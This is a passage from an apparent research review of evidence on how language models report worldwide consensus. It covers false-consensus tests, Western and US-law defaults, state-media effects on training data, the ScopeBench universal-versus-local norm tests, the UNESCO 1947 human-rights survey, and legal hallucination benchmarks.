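Compression can even be sensible when the question is about one country, since someone who knows little about Chad does best to guess near the world average. To minimise squared error, estimates with a correlation of 0.27 should have only about 0.27 times the real spread, so by that standard GPT-5's estimates are too far apart. But counting such cautious guesses as facts can misstate how many societies accept a behaviour. A model that put all 90 societies at 0.3 would imply unanimous acceptance, although in the illustration 31% of societies reject the behaviour. It would be better to estimate the probability that each society accepts it and average the results. Even a model with no information about individual societies would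 then get the correct share, 69%, if it gave each one a 69% chance.

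## Experiments on whose viewpoint a model assumes

When a question names no society, the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested give ratings close to their own estimates of American or Australian norms. A model reporting global consensus could make a similar mistake by treating its own opinion as the common one, or the customs of English-speaking countries as universal. Researchers have looked for both errors, but mostly by asking models for opinions or advice, so the evidence about how models report consensus is indirect.

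### The false consensus effect in people

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices and beliefs, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. In an example from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, 30% of the college students sampled believed in technologically advanced aliens, and those students estimated that about 60% of their peers did too. Neither teaching people about the effect nor offering them large rewards for accuracy seems to remove it.

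Lee Ross and colleagues published the classic experiments in 1977. They tested 504 Stanford undergraduates, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of human experiments rebuilt for AI models. Of these, 320 read one of four stories, chose between two options and estimated what percentage of their peers would choose the same way. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three. Students who preferred to work alone estimated that 67.4% of others would too, while those who preferred groups estimated that 45.9% would prefer to work alone. The 21.5-point gap measures the effect.

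A person's own choice is some evidence of what others choose, so a gap between the estimates of people who chose differently doesn't by itself prove bad reasoning. Someone who starts out thinking every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, and whose only evidence is their own choice, should estimate that 67% of people choose the same option. Two such people who chose differently would give estimates 33 points apart. A large gap is harder to justify in language models, because they have learned from text by millions of people and one more opinion should hardly change their estimates.

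### Looking for the effect in models

In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave Ross's four stories to four models. The models' free choices were too one-sided to use (GPT-4 chose the individual paper 40 times out of 40), so the researchers told each model that it was a student who had already chosen a particular option, and asked what percentage of people would agree. They repeated this with 40 invented students, half Korean and half American. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

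| Story | People, 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term paper: alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Supermarket: sign or refuse | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Traffic ticket: pay or contest | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Space research: vote for or against | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

The models' average gap was 10.6 points, compared with 19.3 for people. Twelve of the 16 gaps were statistically significant, but significance was easy to reach because the 40 students' answers varied so little that even Llama's one-point gap qualified. Some of the large gaps may come from a model repeating the same estimate regardless of the option. Claude on the term paper and GPT-4 on space research estimated about 60% agreement for whichever option the researchers had assigned, which is enough to produce a 20-point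 gap.

A bigger limitation is that the assigned choice was not the model's own. The experiment shows that telling a model which side it is on can change its estimate of public opinion. An argument could change it even more. When the researchers added reasoning against the assigned choice in the supermarket story, Claude's gap went from 25.5 points to -29.5, meaning Claude now rated an option as less popular when it was the assigned one. A user who argues for a position before asking what most people think may influence the answer.

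The models may also have recognised the stories, which psychologists have discussed for decades. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the effect of such recognition using Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt presented the task as routine, but conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly conformed either way.

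In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they themselves agreed with each of 4,407 everyday statements, and whether most other people would. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time. A model that projected its own opinions onto others would produce this pattern, but so would a well-informed model with ordinary opinions, since most people do accept many of the statements. Cases where a model disagrees with the majority help distinguish these explanations. Claude 3 Opus, for example, rejected "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would accept it, as 12 of 21 human raters did.

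A direct test for consensus reports would be to change a model's opinion of, for example, the death penalty through extra training, and then check whether its estimate of world opinion also changed. These studies make it plausible that a model's own opinion affects its estimate, but they don't show how large the effect is.

### Evidence for a Western default

There is stronger evidence that models' opinions and advice lean towards Western values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) describes two early questionnaire studies. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers on psychological measures most resembled those of people in WEIRD countries. Tao and colleagues (2024) used ten survey questions, on topics such as trust, national pride and abortion, to place five GPT models on a map of the values of 107 countries. One axis runs from survival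 to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they give them questionnaires. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, including whether to accept an arranged marriage and whether to leave ageing parents for a job abroad. The prompts covered ten countries and nine languages. Two other language models rated the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these ratings with a score for each country based on the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and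 0.82 for India, but the advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than the country's survey score. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes of a group-minded Japan.

The reversal for Japan depends heavily on how the audit calculated the survey scores. Japan's survey score is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no reply to those could score as more individualist than the survey. The paper explains scores of 5.00 as national averages at the end of the survey's answer scale, but that would require every respondent to give the most extreme answer. More likely, the calculation gave 5 to the highest-scoring country, which would make the survey scores relative to other countries, while the ratings of the advice are absolute. Lowering those four scores from 5 to 4 would shrink Japan's gap from -0.43 to -0.03.

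The audit may also have used the wrong survey questions. It takes its divorce scores from question 45 of the World Values Survey, but *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) lists divorce as question 185.

These problems also affect the 0.76 average, so the ratings of the advice are more reliable evidence than the gaps. In English with no country named, the advice averaged 4.23. Adding "I am from India" lowered the average to 3.05, and the figures for Japan and Nigeria were 3.50 and 3.78. The models adapted, but nearly all the averages stayed above the midpoint of 3. Part of this lean may come from the dilemmas, many of which describe someone who already wants to go against their family.

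In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence of what models assume when nobody names a country. They turned descriptions of customs in 75 countries into 9,261 scenarios, such as what a host should do with a wrapped birthday present (in Indonesia, put it aside to open later). Three open models gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether it matched the custom. When the scenario named no country, the advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

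The researchers also compared the numbers inside each model just before it began to answer, with and without the country's name. Naming the United States changed them least, which suggests that the models were already treating the scenario as American. The more a country's name changed these numbers, the more it tended to improve the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across countries.

The customs came from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website. If the site mostly covers customs that would surprise English-speaking readers, the test exaggerates how often an Anglophone default gives the wrong answer. A model could also assume that a birthday party is American and still answer correctly when asked what hosts do in most countries.

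### Is the questionnaire to blame?

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao and colleagues' test with twelve models. Eleven came from the United States, Europe and China, and the other was AceGPT, an Arabic-focused model with Saudi and Chinese developers. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map. All ten, including four Chinese models, fell in the self-expression half, and their average position was close to the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models. AceGPT could not be placed because it refused to answer the question on national pride, so the result does not show that Arab models lean toward Western values.

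If training text caused the Western lean, one would expect Chinese models to be closer to China. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore suspect the instrument, which consists of ten questions in English whose answers a formula reduces to two coordinates. They also found that the coordinates are unstable. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. For each model and question, they calculated

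noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

where each variation is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), which means that the noise was larger than the typical difference between models.

This is a good reason not to claim that one model is more Swedish than another. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models in general lean West, because the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from each other. If all models gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and slight noise would push the ratio above 1. The positions of Chinese models don't rule out training text as a cause, since Chinese developers also train on English text. The researchers acknowledge that asking only in English leaves the question open.

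The explanations make different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Possible source of the lean | What researchers should find |
| --- | --- |
| Training text | Otherwise identical models trained on different mixes of text answer the same questions differently |
| Training on people's preferences | The lean appears or grows between pre-training and the finished chatbot |
| The questionnaire | The lean shrinks with other questions, other languages or free answers |

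Comparing existing models can't separate these causes well. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its training text, the languages its model supports and its moderation rules together. But Arif and colleagues found an Anglophone default in both free answers and the models' internal numbers, so Tao's ten questions can't fully explain it.

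### Changing the language of the question

Vicario and colleagues tested the effect of language, but only on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model. They asked it how justifiable 13 acts are, such as cheating on taxes and divorce, using the languages in which each country had been surveyed. The questions did not name the country, so any difference between the answers had to come from the language or from chance. They asked ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

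The model's answers varied between languages, but they did not reproduce the moral differences between countries. They matched public opinion best in English-speaking and western European countries. They also understated the differences between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world, mainly because answers about personal matters such as abortion, divorce and homosexuality stayed close to typical WEIRD opinion in every language. One passage in the paper describes these answers as more restrictive than opinion outside the WEIRD countries, but the paper's discussion implies that they were more permissive. The model was stricter than the public on tax evasion and bribery almost everywhere. Its answers on political violence differed more between countries than public opinion does.

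Newer models differ in how they respond to a prompt's language. Jeripity Venkata compared English and local-language prompts that named the same country. The local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, while GPT-5.4's advice showed no statistically significant change. A user who switches to Hindi to get a more Indian answer may instead get a more individualist one, depending on the chatbot.

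### State media in the training text

The text available in a language also depends on who controls publishing. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset for passages that overlapped with news the government had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total), about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

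The researchers gave Llama 2 extra training on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 of the articles called it "a democratic country". Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. The experiment probably overstates the influence of state media in normal training, because the text a model is trained on last tends to affect it more. But the experiment could change the training text while keeping the questions the same, which comparisons of finished models cannot do.

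Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to questions about China without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of pairs. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

The researchers then studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its main language's speakers. The less press freedom a country had, the more its own language, compared with English, tended to produce answers favourable to those in power. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report that the pattern persists in GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

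All these questions were about governments and leaders, so the results may not extend to norms about divorce or table manners. They are more relevant to issues such as whether most countries accept a government's territorial claim or its treatment of dissidents.

### Why adding languages does not make an answer representative

Someone who distrusts an English answer could ask the same question in fifty languages and average the replies. Each reply can be thought of as

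reply = true figure + error shared by all languages + error specific to that language

Averaging reduces only the last term. Suppose 40% of the world's people accept some practice, and a model's estimates are 10 points too high in every language because they lean towards Western opinion. The average will stay near 50% no matter how many languages the user adds. The language-specific errors may not cancel out either, since they may be in the same direction if many of the added languages come from countries with controlled media.

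Languages are also a poor substitute for societies. In the study by Vicario and colleagues, the model's Arabic answers represent Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, and its Spanish answers represent twelve places from Mexico to Uruguay. Hindi alone represents India, where hundreds of millions of people speak other languages. Weighting languages equally would make Icelandic count as much as Hindi. Weighting them by number of speakers would correct this but would not show how Egyptians differ from Moroccans.

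A second language is more useful as a check on the first. If a chatbot describes Vietnamese politics differently in Vietnamese and in English, at least one answer is incomplete or slanted, and the user has reason to look for a survey or a legal text. The comparison can't show which answer is better, because English text about Vietnam has its own gaps and biases.

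## Tests of whether models can tell universal norms from local ones

A model that takes the customs of English-speaking countries as its default may present a local rule as universal. It could also make the opposite mistake and describe a ban on torture as a Western preference. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models for both errors on 3,323 norms. The format of the question strongly affected which error a model made.

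### How ScopeBench labels norms

Each norm is labeled *universal* or *specific*. A universal norm binds everyone regardless of culture, like the ban on torture in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A specific norm belongs to a particular community, like the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which resembles a funeral rite.

The 2,348 specific norms come from 49 countries, some through a survey of residents and the rest from existing collections. The 975 universal norms come from documents: 647 from safety and ethics datasets for testing AI, 176 from human-rights instruments, 100 from standards of medical ethics and 52 from theories of values.

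Three annotators reviewed each candidate norm with its proposed label, and the researchers kept the norm if at least two agreed with the label. This step removed 1,022 of 4,345 candidates. Seeing the label first probably raised agreement. But when two people labelled 100 norms from scratch, with a third settling their disagreements, the result matched ScopeBench's labels 94% of the time.

Liang and colleagues define three errors:

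- *Scope inflation* means treating a specific norm as universal, for example by telling everyone in the world how to place their chopsticks.
- *Scope deflation* means treating a universal norm as specific, for example by calling the ban on torture a European custom.
- *Scope displacement* means giving a specific norm to the wrong culture.

The inflation rate is a percentage of the specific norms, and the deflation rate is a percentage of the universal ones.

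### Results by format

The researchers asked about the norms in three formats. With *two labels*, the model was given only the norm and classified it as universal or specific. With *multiple choice*, it picked the norm's origin from four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". With *one country at a time*, it answered four separate yes-or-no questions, each about whether the norm was specifically tied to a given country. For a specific norm, these four countries were the one it came from, another in the same region and two from other regions.

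The table gives deflation and then inflation, in percent, for six of the models.

| Model | Two labels | Multiple choice | One country at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.8 / 4.2 | 7.7 / 5.1 | 0.1 / 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0 / 3.4 | 19.5 / 5.4 | 0.2 / 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.2 / 5.5 | 4.1 / 6.3 | 0.0 / 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.6 / 3.2 | 7.3 / 6.5 | 0.1 / 21.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.9 / 1.1 | 4.9 / 5.8 | 0.2 / 8.6 |
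| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5 / 3.1 | 18.4 / 1.8 | 1.4 / 33.0 |

With two labels, every model's inflation rate was below 8%, while deflation rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked about one country at a time, deflation stayed below 2% for every model and inflation ranged from 3% to 33%.

### Why the format reverses the error

Liang and colleagues attribute the reversal to anchoring, meaning that the options shown influence the choice. In their view, showing a "universal" option makes models less likely to inflate local norms, and showing countries makes them more likely to assign universal norms to one country. The second part fits the six Llama and Mistral models, whose deflation rates rose from about 2% or less with two labels to between 14% and 22% with multiple choice. It doesn't fit the other 15, whose deflation rates all fell when the countries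 appeared.

Much of the reversal comes from the scoring. Each question asks about only one country, so a model can't call a norm universal. The researchers instead count inflation whenever the model answers yes for any country other than the source. This gives the model three chances to make an error on each specific norm. If it has a 12% chance of answering yes for each wrong country, and the answers are independent, its inflation rate will be 1 − 0.88³, or 32%.

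Deflation becomes a hard error to make, because the question asks whether people in a country would follow the norm while most other cultures would not expect it. For a ban on torture, the answer is plainly no. A model that answered no to everything would have no inflation and no deflation. Claude Haiku 4.5 came fairly close. It had the lowest inflation rate, 3%, but it also answered no for the correct country on 78% of the specific norms. Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest inflation rate, did so on only 34%.

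Answering yes for two countries also doesn't imply that a norm is universal. Suppose Indonesians and Malaysians both consider it rude to hand someone an object with the left hand. A model that answers yes for both countries is right, but the researchers would count an inflation error because they recorded the norm only under Indonesia.

Much of the published inflation comes from norms for which a model's only extra yes was to the neighbour: 7.0 of GPT-5.4's 10.1 percentage points, 4.7 of Claude Opus 4.7's 7.0 and 11.6 of Llama 4 Maverick's 33.0. These figures are what remains after subtracting the norms for which the model said yes to a country in another region. Some of these answers are real mistakes, since neighbours do have different customs, but the rest may show that a model knows the region well. Religious norms can cause the same problem across regions, because an Islamic rule recorded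 in Indonesia may also apply in Egypt.

### Correcting false statements

In a final test, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 statements that were meant to contain one of the three errors. The 21 models judged whether each statement was accurate, and GPT-5.5 then graded their replies, marking a reply as harmful if the model accepted the error or added a new one. The harmful rate ranged from 29% to 51%, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task. A model's accuracy with two labels hardly predicted this rate (a correlation of 0.09).

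The result most relevant to consensus reports is that models gave harmful replies only 2% to 17% of the time when a statement presented a local custom as a duty for all people. They are therefore fairly good at rejecting a blunt claim that everyone must follow one country's etiquette.

The rates were much higher for universal norms presented as local (44% to 87%) and for norms attributed to a neighbouring country (41% to 71%), but these figures are less reliable. A sentence like "In Norway, people consider it wrong to torture prisoners" ties a universal norm to one country and is still true. GPT-5.5 had instructions to make each norm sound as if it came from one culture or was unique to it, and some of its sentences may also have been true. Two other models graded a sample of the replies and largely agreed with GPT-5.5, but all the graders were told what the supposed error was, so their agreement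 doesn't show that the statements were false.

### Binding everyone and being held by most

ScopeBench labels a norm universal if it ought to bind everyone, whereas a consensus report describes the norms most societies hold. A norm can meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, someone who thinks the ban on slavery is universal in ScopeBench's sense thinks it bound people even when slavery was legal across much of the world. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their label involves a moral commitment that some traditions dispute.

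Their instructions blur the distinction, though. The two-label prompt defines a universal norm as one that "applies broadly across most human societies", which is close to asking the model to report consensus. The UN convention on discrimination against women supplies 22 of the universal norms. A model might label one of these specific because many countries do not follow it, and this would count as deflation even if the model were right about the countries. However, the wording probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4.1's 70%, because the people who labelled 100 norms from scratch had much the same instructions, and their final answers differed from ScopeBench's on only six.

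The source of the universal norms is a bigger problem. Two thirds come from AI safety and ethics datasets, including 113 from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. It may be sensible for a model to refuse these requests in every country, but that is a decision about how AI should behave, and it wasn't based on a count of how many societies share each norm.

The two labels also leave out norms that many societies hold and many others do not. A rule that 120 of 199 countries follow is neither universal nor specific to one culture, but the claim "most countries have this rule" is true. The annotation step probably removed many such norms. In a sample of the discarded candidates, the researchers found that the borderline cases were mostly about hospitality, respect for family and religious diets, where a widely shared value takes different local forms.

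The norms that remained are easier to sort because customs, religious rules and etiquette make up 89% of the specific norms and none of the universal ones. A model can therefore often choose the right label by identifying the type of rule, even if it can't estimate how many societies follow it. A better test for consensus reports would use norms that researchers have measured in many societies, such as the everyday norms surveyed in 90 societies, and ask the model what share of societies accept each one.

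### UNESCO's inquiry of 1947

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the source of 29 of ScopeBench's universal norms, has a similar problem in its history. While a UN commission was preparing the declaration, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, tried to establish which principles could support it. UNESCO's head, the British biologist Julian Huxley, hoped to develop a "world philosophy".

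The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights Back to the Future* (2018) reports that UNESCO sent out between 150 and 170 questionnaires in March and April 1947 and received around 60 replies, a response rate of 35% to 40%. Respondents included Gandhi, the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce and the Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the project, wrote that the answers reflected "nearly all the world's national groups". Seven of the eight experts who evaluated them were European or American. The UN commission then voted 8 to 4 against distributing UNESCO's report. The vote is little evidence of the quality of the replies, because most of the commission's members apparently had not known about the survey.

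The survey became much more influential half a century later. In 2005 a political theorist told Mark Goodale, an American anthropologist, that UNESCO had proved that the principles of human rights are present in every culture. Goodale recounts in *Letters to the Contrary* that the theorist was relying on a 2001 book by Mary Ann Glendon. Her main source was a 1949 UNESCO volume containing 30 of the replies.

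Goodale searched the archives and found 22 more replies, along with letters from people explaining why they had refused to take part. The 1949 volume did not mention the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, although he had sent UNESCO a draft of what became the American Anthropological Association's statement on human rights. According to Goodale, that statement stressed that anthropological evidence did not support universality. The art historian Herbert Read also dissented, replying that rights and freedoms did not seem to him "to exist on the universal scale".

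Goodale thinks it implausible that the UNESCO survey demonstrated universality. Even if all 60 respondents had agreed, the survey would have shown only what 60 people selected by UNESCO thought. Gandhi's letter, for example, is not a measure of Indian opinion. Successive books nevertheless repeated the claim of universality with increasing certainty, and a language model trained on them could easily repeat it too.

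None of this shows that human rights are merely Western. Their defenders can point to the human-rights treaties that states have ratified since the survey, which are much stronger evidence. Kennedy cited one example in *Roper*, the near-universal ratification of the Convention on the Rights of the Child. The ratifying states can be counted out of a known total, and they include many countries that were still colonies in 1947. This strongly supports the claim that nearly all governments have accepted certain obligations towards children.

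Ratification is weaker evidence of what people believe or what officials do, as Scalia's complaint about paper promises suggests. It also varies from treaty to treaty. China, India, Russia and the United States have not ratified the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court and supplies another 29 of ScopeBench's universal norms. In any case, treaties that states can ratify account for only 133 of the 975 universal norms, or 14%. (The declaration itself is a resolution of the UN General Assembly, so states do not ratify it.)

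### Developers' guidance on shared values

Developers also have to decide which values their models may treat as shared. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company hopes that Claude will be ethical in a way that "many humans across ethical traditions would recognize" as sensible and culturally savvy (quoted by thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). This is a modest standard, since "many" is weaker than "most", and people can find someone's conduct sensible without sharing their values. An article in Lawfare questions how widely the constitution's approach can apply, because many traditions place family, community or collective harmony above individual autonomy.

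OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, distinguishes between two kinds of moral question in its version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should say clearly that these are wrong. This instruction concerns the model's own view and gives it no reason to add that most societies have always agreed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to this guidance.

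The same part of the Model Spec does rely on consensus reports, though less visibly. When a topic has several sides, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The model must therefore estimate how widely people accept each view, but OpenAI does not say whether that means people in the user's country or in the world. A model that bases its estimates on American opinion could present a balanced account of the American debate as a balanced account of the global one.

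One of OpenAI's examples shows how such a report can appear in an ordinary answer. A user asks whether Afghans still use jirgas, traditional councils of elders. The reply OpenAI approves of explains what jirgas do, mentions criticism on human-rights grounds and adds that they "remain important to many communities". That is probably true, and a casual question may not need more. But the reply gives no figure or source, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means most of Afghanistan or a few districts.

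## Tests of what models know about law in different countries

To report correctly that most legal systems have a rule, a model needs information about many of them, including those with little text online. Researchers have mostly tested this knowledge in one or a few countries at a time. Their questions are often harder than asking whether a country has a certain rule, so the error rates don't directly measure how well a model can count the countries that have it. They do help show where such a count is likely to be wrong.

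### Which country's law a model assumes

A *jurisdictional default* is the country whose law a model assumes when the question names none. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) measured it in seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. The researchers gave each model 60 short topics, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", in English and in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, they gave every topic once alone, once with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and once with an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's law each one described.

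When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the English answers assumed US law and 53.3% of the Chinese answers assumed Chinese law. The table shows percentages of answers, pooled across the American and Chinese models.

| What the answer described | English, no instruction | English, one answer | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, one answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US law | 23.6 | 74.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
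| Chinese law | 3.6 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 53.3 |
| The law of another single place | 1.2 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Several named countries | 46.2 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| No particular country ("generic") | 25.5 | 8.3 | 35.5 | 42.9 |

Requiring models to give only one answer tripled the share of English answers that assumed US law but hardly changed the share of Chinese answers that assumed Chinese law. The developer's country doesn't explain why the models assumed US law, because models from Chinese developers did so in 81% of these English answers and models from American developers in 70%.

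A default can be a sensible guess. Most people who write in Chinese live in mainland China, though a user in Taiwan or Singapore would get the wrong law. The guess is less reliable in English, because someone who asks about the minimum wage could easily live in Ireland, India or Nigeria.

The generic answers, about a third of the 2,520 answers, matter most for consensus reports. Wang and Suresh give the example "most countries use a progressive income-tax schedule with brackets and deductions", which reports a consensus without saying how many countries share it. The claim is probably true, but a false one would have received the same label because the researchers did not check accuracy. They also did not record how many generic answers made claims about most countries. They treat generic answers as more cautious than choosing one country without saying so, which is fair if the user wants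 to know their own rights. But a generic answer may still describe American law with the names left out.

The labels are fairly reliable. A second annotator, who relabelled 150 answers, agreed with the first on 125 (83%). The prompts are somewhat unrealistic, since people usually ask full questions that contain hints about where they live. The study also covers only two languages and includes no prompts about what most countries do, so it doesn't show that the American default distorts answers about the whole world.

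An older experiment, Engel's *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?* (2024), deliberately used the language of the prompt as a stand-in for country. In its scenario, a caterer had agreed to supply 200 wedding meals with guinea fowl at 90 euros each, but demanded 120 euros after bird flu drove up the price of poultry. Engel asked GPT-3.5 100 times in each of four languages whether a court would adjust the contract. The answer was yes more than two thirds of the time in German, about half the time in English, a little over a third of the time in French and almost never in Italian.

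Engel could not tell whether the model had picked up differences in law or in social attitudes. The French answers may also have reflected old law, since France changed its code in 2016 to let a party seek renegotiation in such cases. A simpler problem with the Italian result is that the instructions asked whether adjusting the contract would be just and did not mention a court. The experiment is mainly of historical interest because it used only one case and a model that is now obsolete. Even in 2024, newer models varied their answers too little for Engel's method to work.

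### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

If a question names a place, the model doesn't have to assume one, but it may still get that place's law wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) followed the functional method by asking how the law in three cities handles the same 100 practical problems. The problems came from a legal advice forum on Reddit and concerned housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. One was how long a landlord can keep a former tenant's deposit.

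The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer each question, cite a law and summarise it. They asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent reply, which left 900 replies. Two lawyers then looked up the cited laws. They counted a summary as a minor hallucination if it was right in most essential respects, and as a major one if it was less accurate.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
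| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The rate of major hallucinations is more relevant to a count of countries. One model correctly stated that California landlords have 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, which was a minor hallucination. That mistake would not affect a tally of deadlines. In one major case, a model was asked what happens in Sydney when a defendant flees before trial, and it cited a provision about people whose parole has been revoked.

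These rates somewhat understate how often the models hallucinate, because they include 86 replies that no written law applied, none of which counted as a hallucination. Without those replies, the overall rates rise to 50%, 61% and 68%.

Curran and colleagues suspect that models do better on laws that people write about more. The Australian results fit this explanation. Models hallucinated 39% of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, which applies throughout Australia, and all 32 times when they cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only the state of New South Wales. But Los Angeles may have had other advantages. Many of the forum posts were probably American, because the researchers had to remove terms like "DMV" (the American vehicle licensing office). California has also gathered much of its law into a few large codes, so the models cited only 37 different laws there,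 compared with 78 in London.

Hallucinations were less common when more of a model's ten replies were identical, with a correlation of -0.89 for all hallucinations and -0.94 for major ones. These figures compare groups of replies, so they overstate how well repetition predicts whether any single reply contains a hallucination. For GPT-4o, the correlation was only -0.60. Asking the same question again can reveal that a model is guessing, but it is less useful for catching mistakes the model makes consistently.

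All three cities are in rich, English-speaking, common law countries, so the gaps between legal systems worldwide are probably larger. The models date from late 2024, and current ones probably make fewer errors.

### Colombia

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 newer models a much larger test on the law of Colombia, a Spanish-speaking civil law country. The models had no internet access and answered 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. Of these, 305 were multiple choice and 737 required a written answer.

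On multiple choice, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, the median model 73% and the weakest 58%. These scores may overstate what the models know, because the wording of the options can give away the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models answered legal exams from the options alone. On the other hand, some of the hardest Colombian questions were unfair, because they concerned a document that the models had not received or a ruling issued after their training.

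For written answers, no model averaged more than 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. Two models, one of them among the 15 being tested, scored each answer mostly on the facts it shared with an expert's answer, so a correct answer could lose points for leaving something out. In a separate check, a legal team judged 41.8% of a sample of answers useful to a practising lawyer, while an AI judge accepted only 8.8% of the same sample. The low scores are therefore better evidence of which models are stronger than of how often they are wrong.

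The evidence on citations is firmer. In a sample of 350 questions, the models cited 5,140 numbered legal provisions, and the AI judge found 53.2% of the citations correct. Another 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% to one that did not exist. The legal team agreed with the judge's warnings about bad citations in 91% of the answers it checked. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but the legal team found that it graded its own answers more harshly than most.

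The models did worst on exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a recent statute lists a mediator's duties. Questions about whether a rule exists at all were also among the hardest, with an average correctness score of 0.28. A consensus report depends on the answers to these questions, though it seldom needs such exact facts.

A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, worse than Gemini alone, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among only the strongest models might have done better, but it would still fail on questions where they share a mistake.

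The study has no comparison country, so it can't show that models know less about Colombia than about the United States. It does help fill a gap in legal benchmarks from Latin America. In an earlier review of 41 legal benchmarks, Manrique and two co-authors found only six from the region, all Brazilian.

### Saudi Arabia, Asia and Africa

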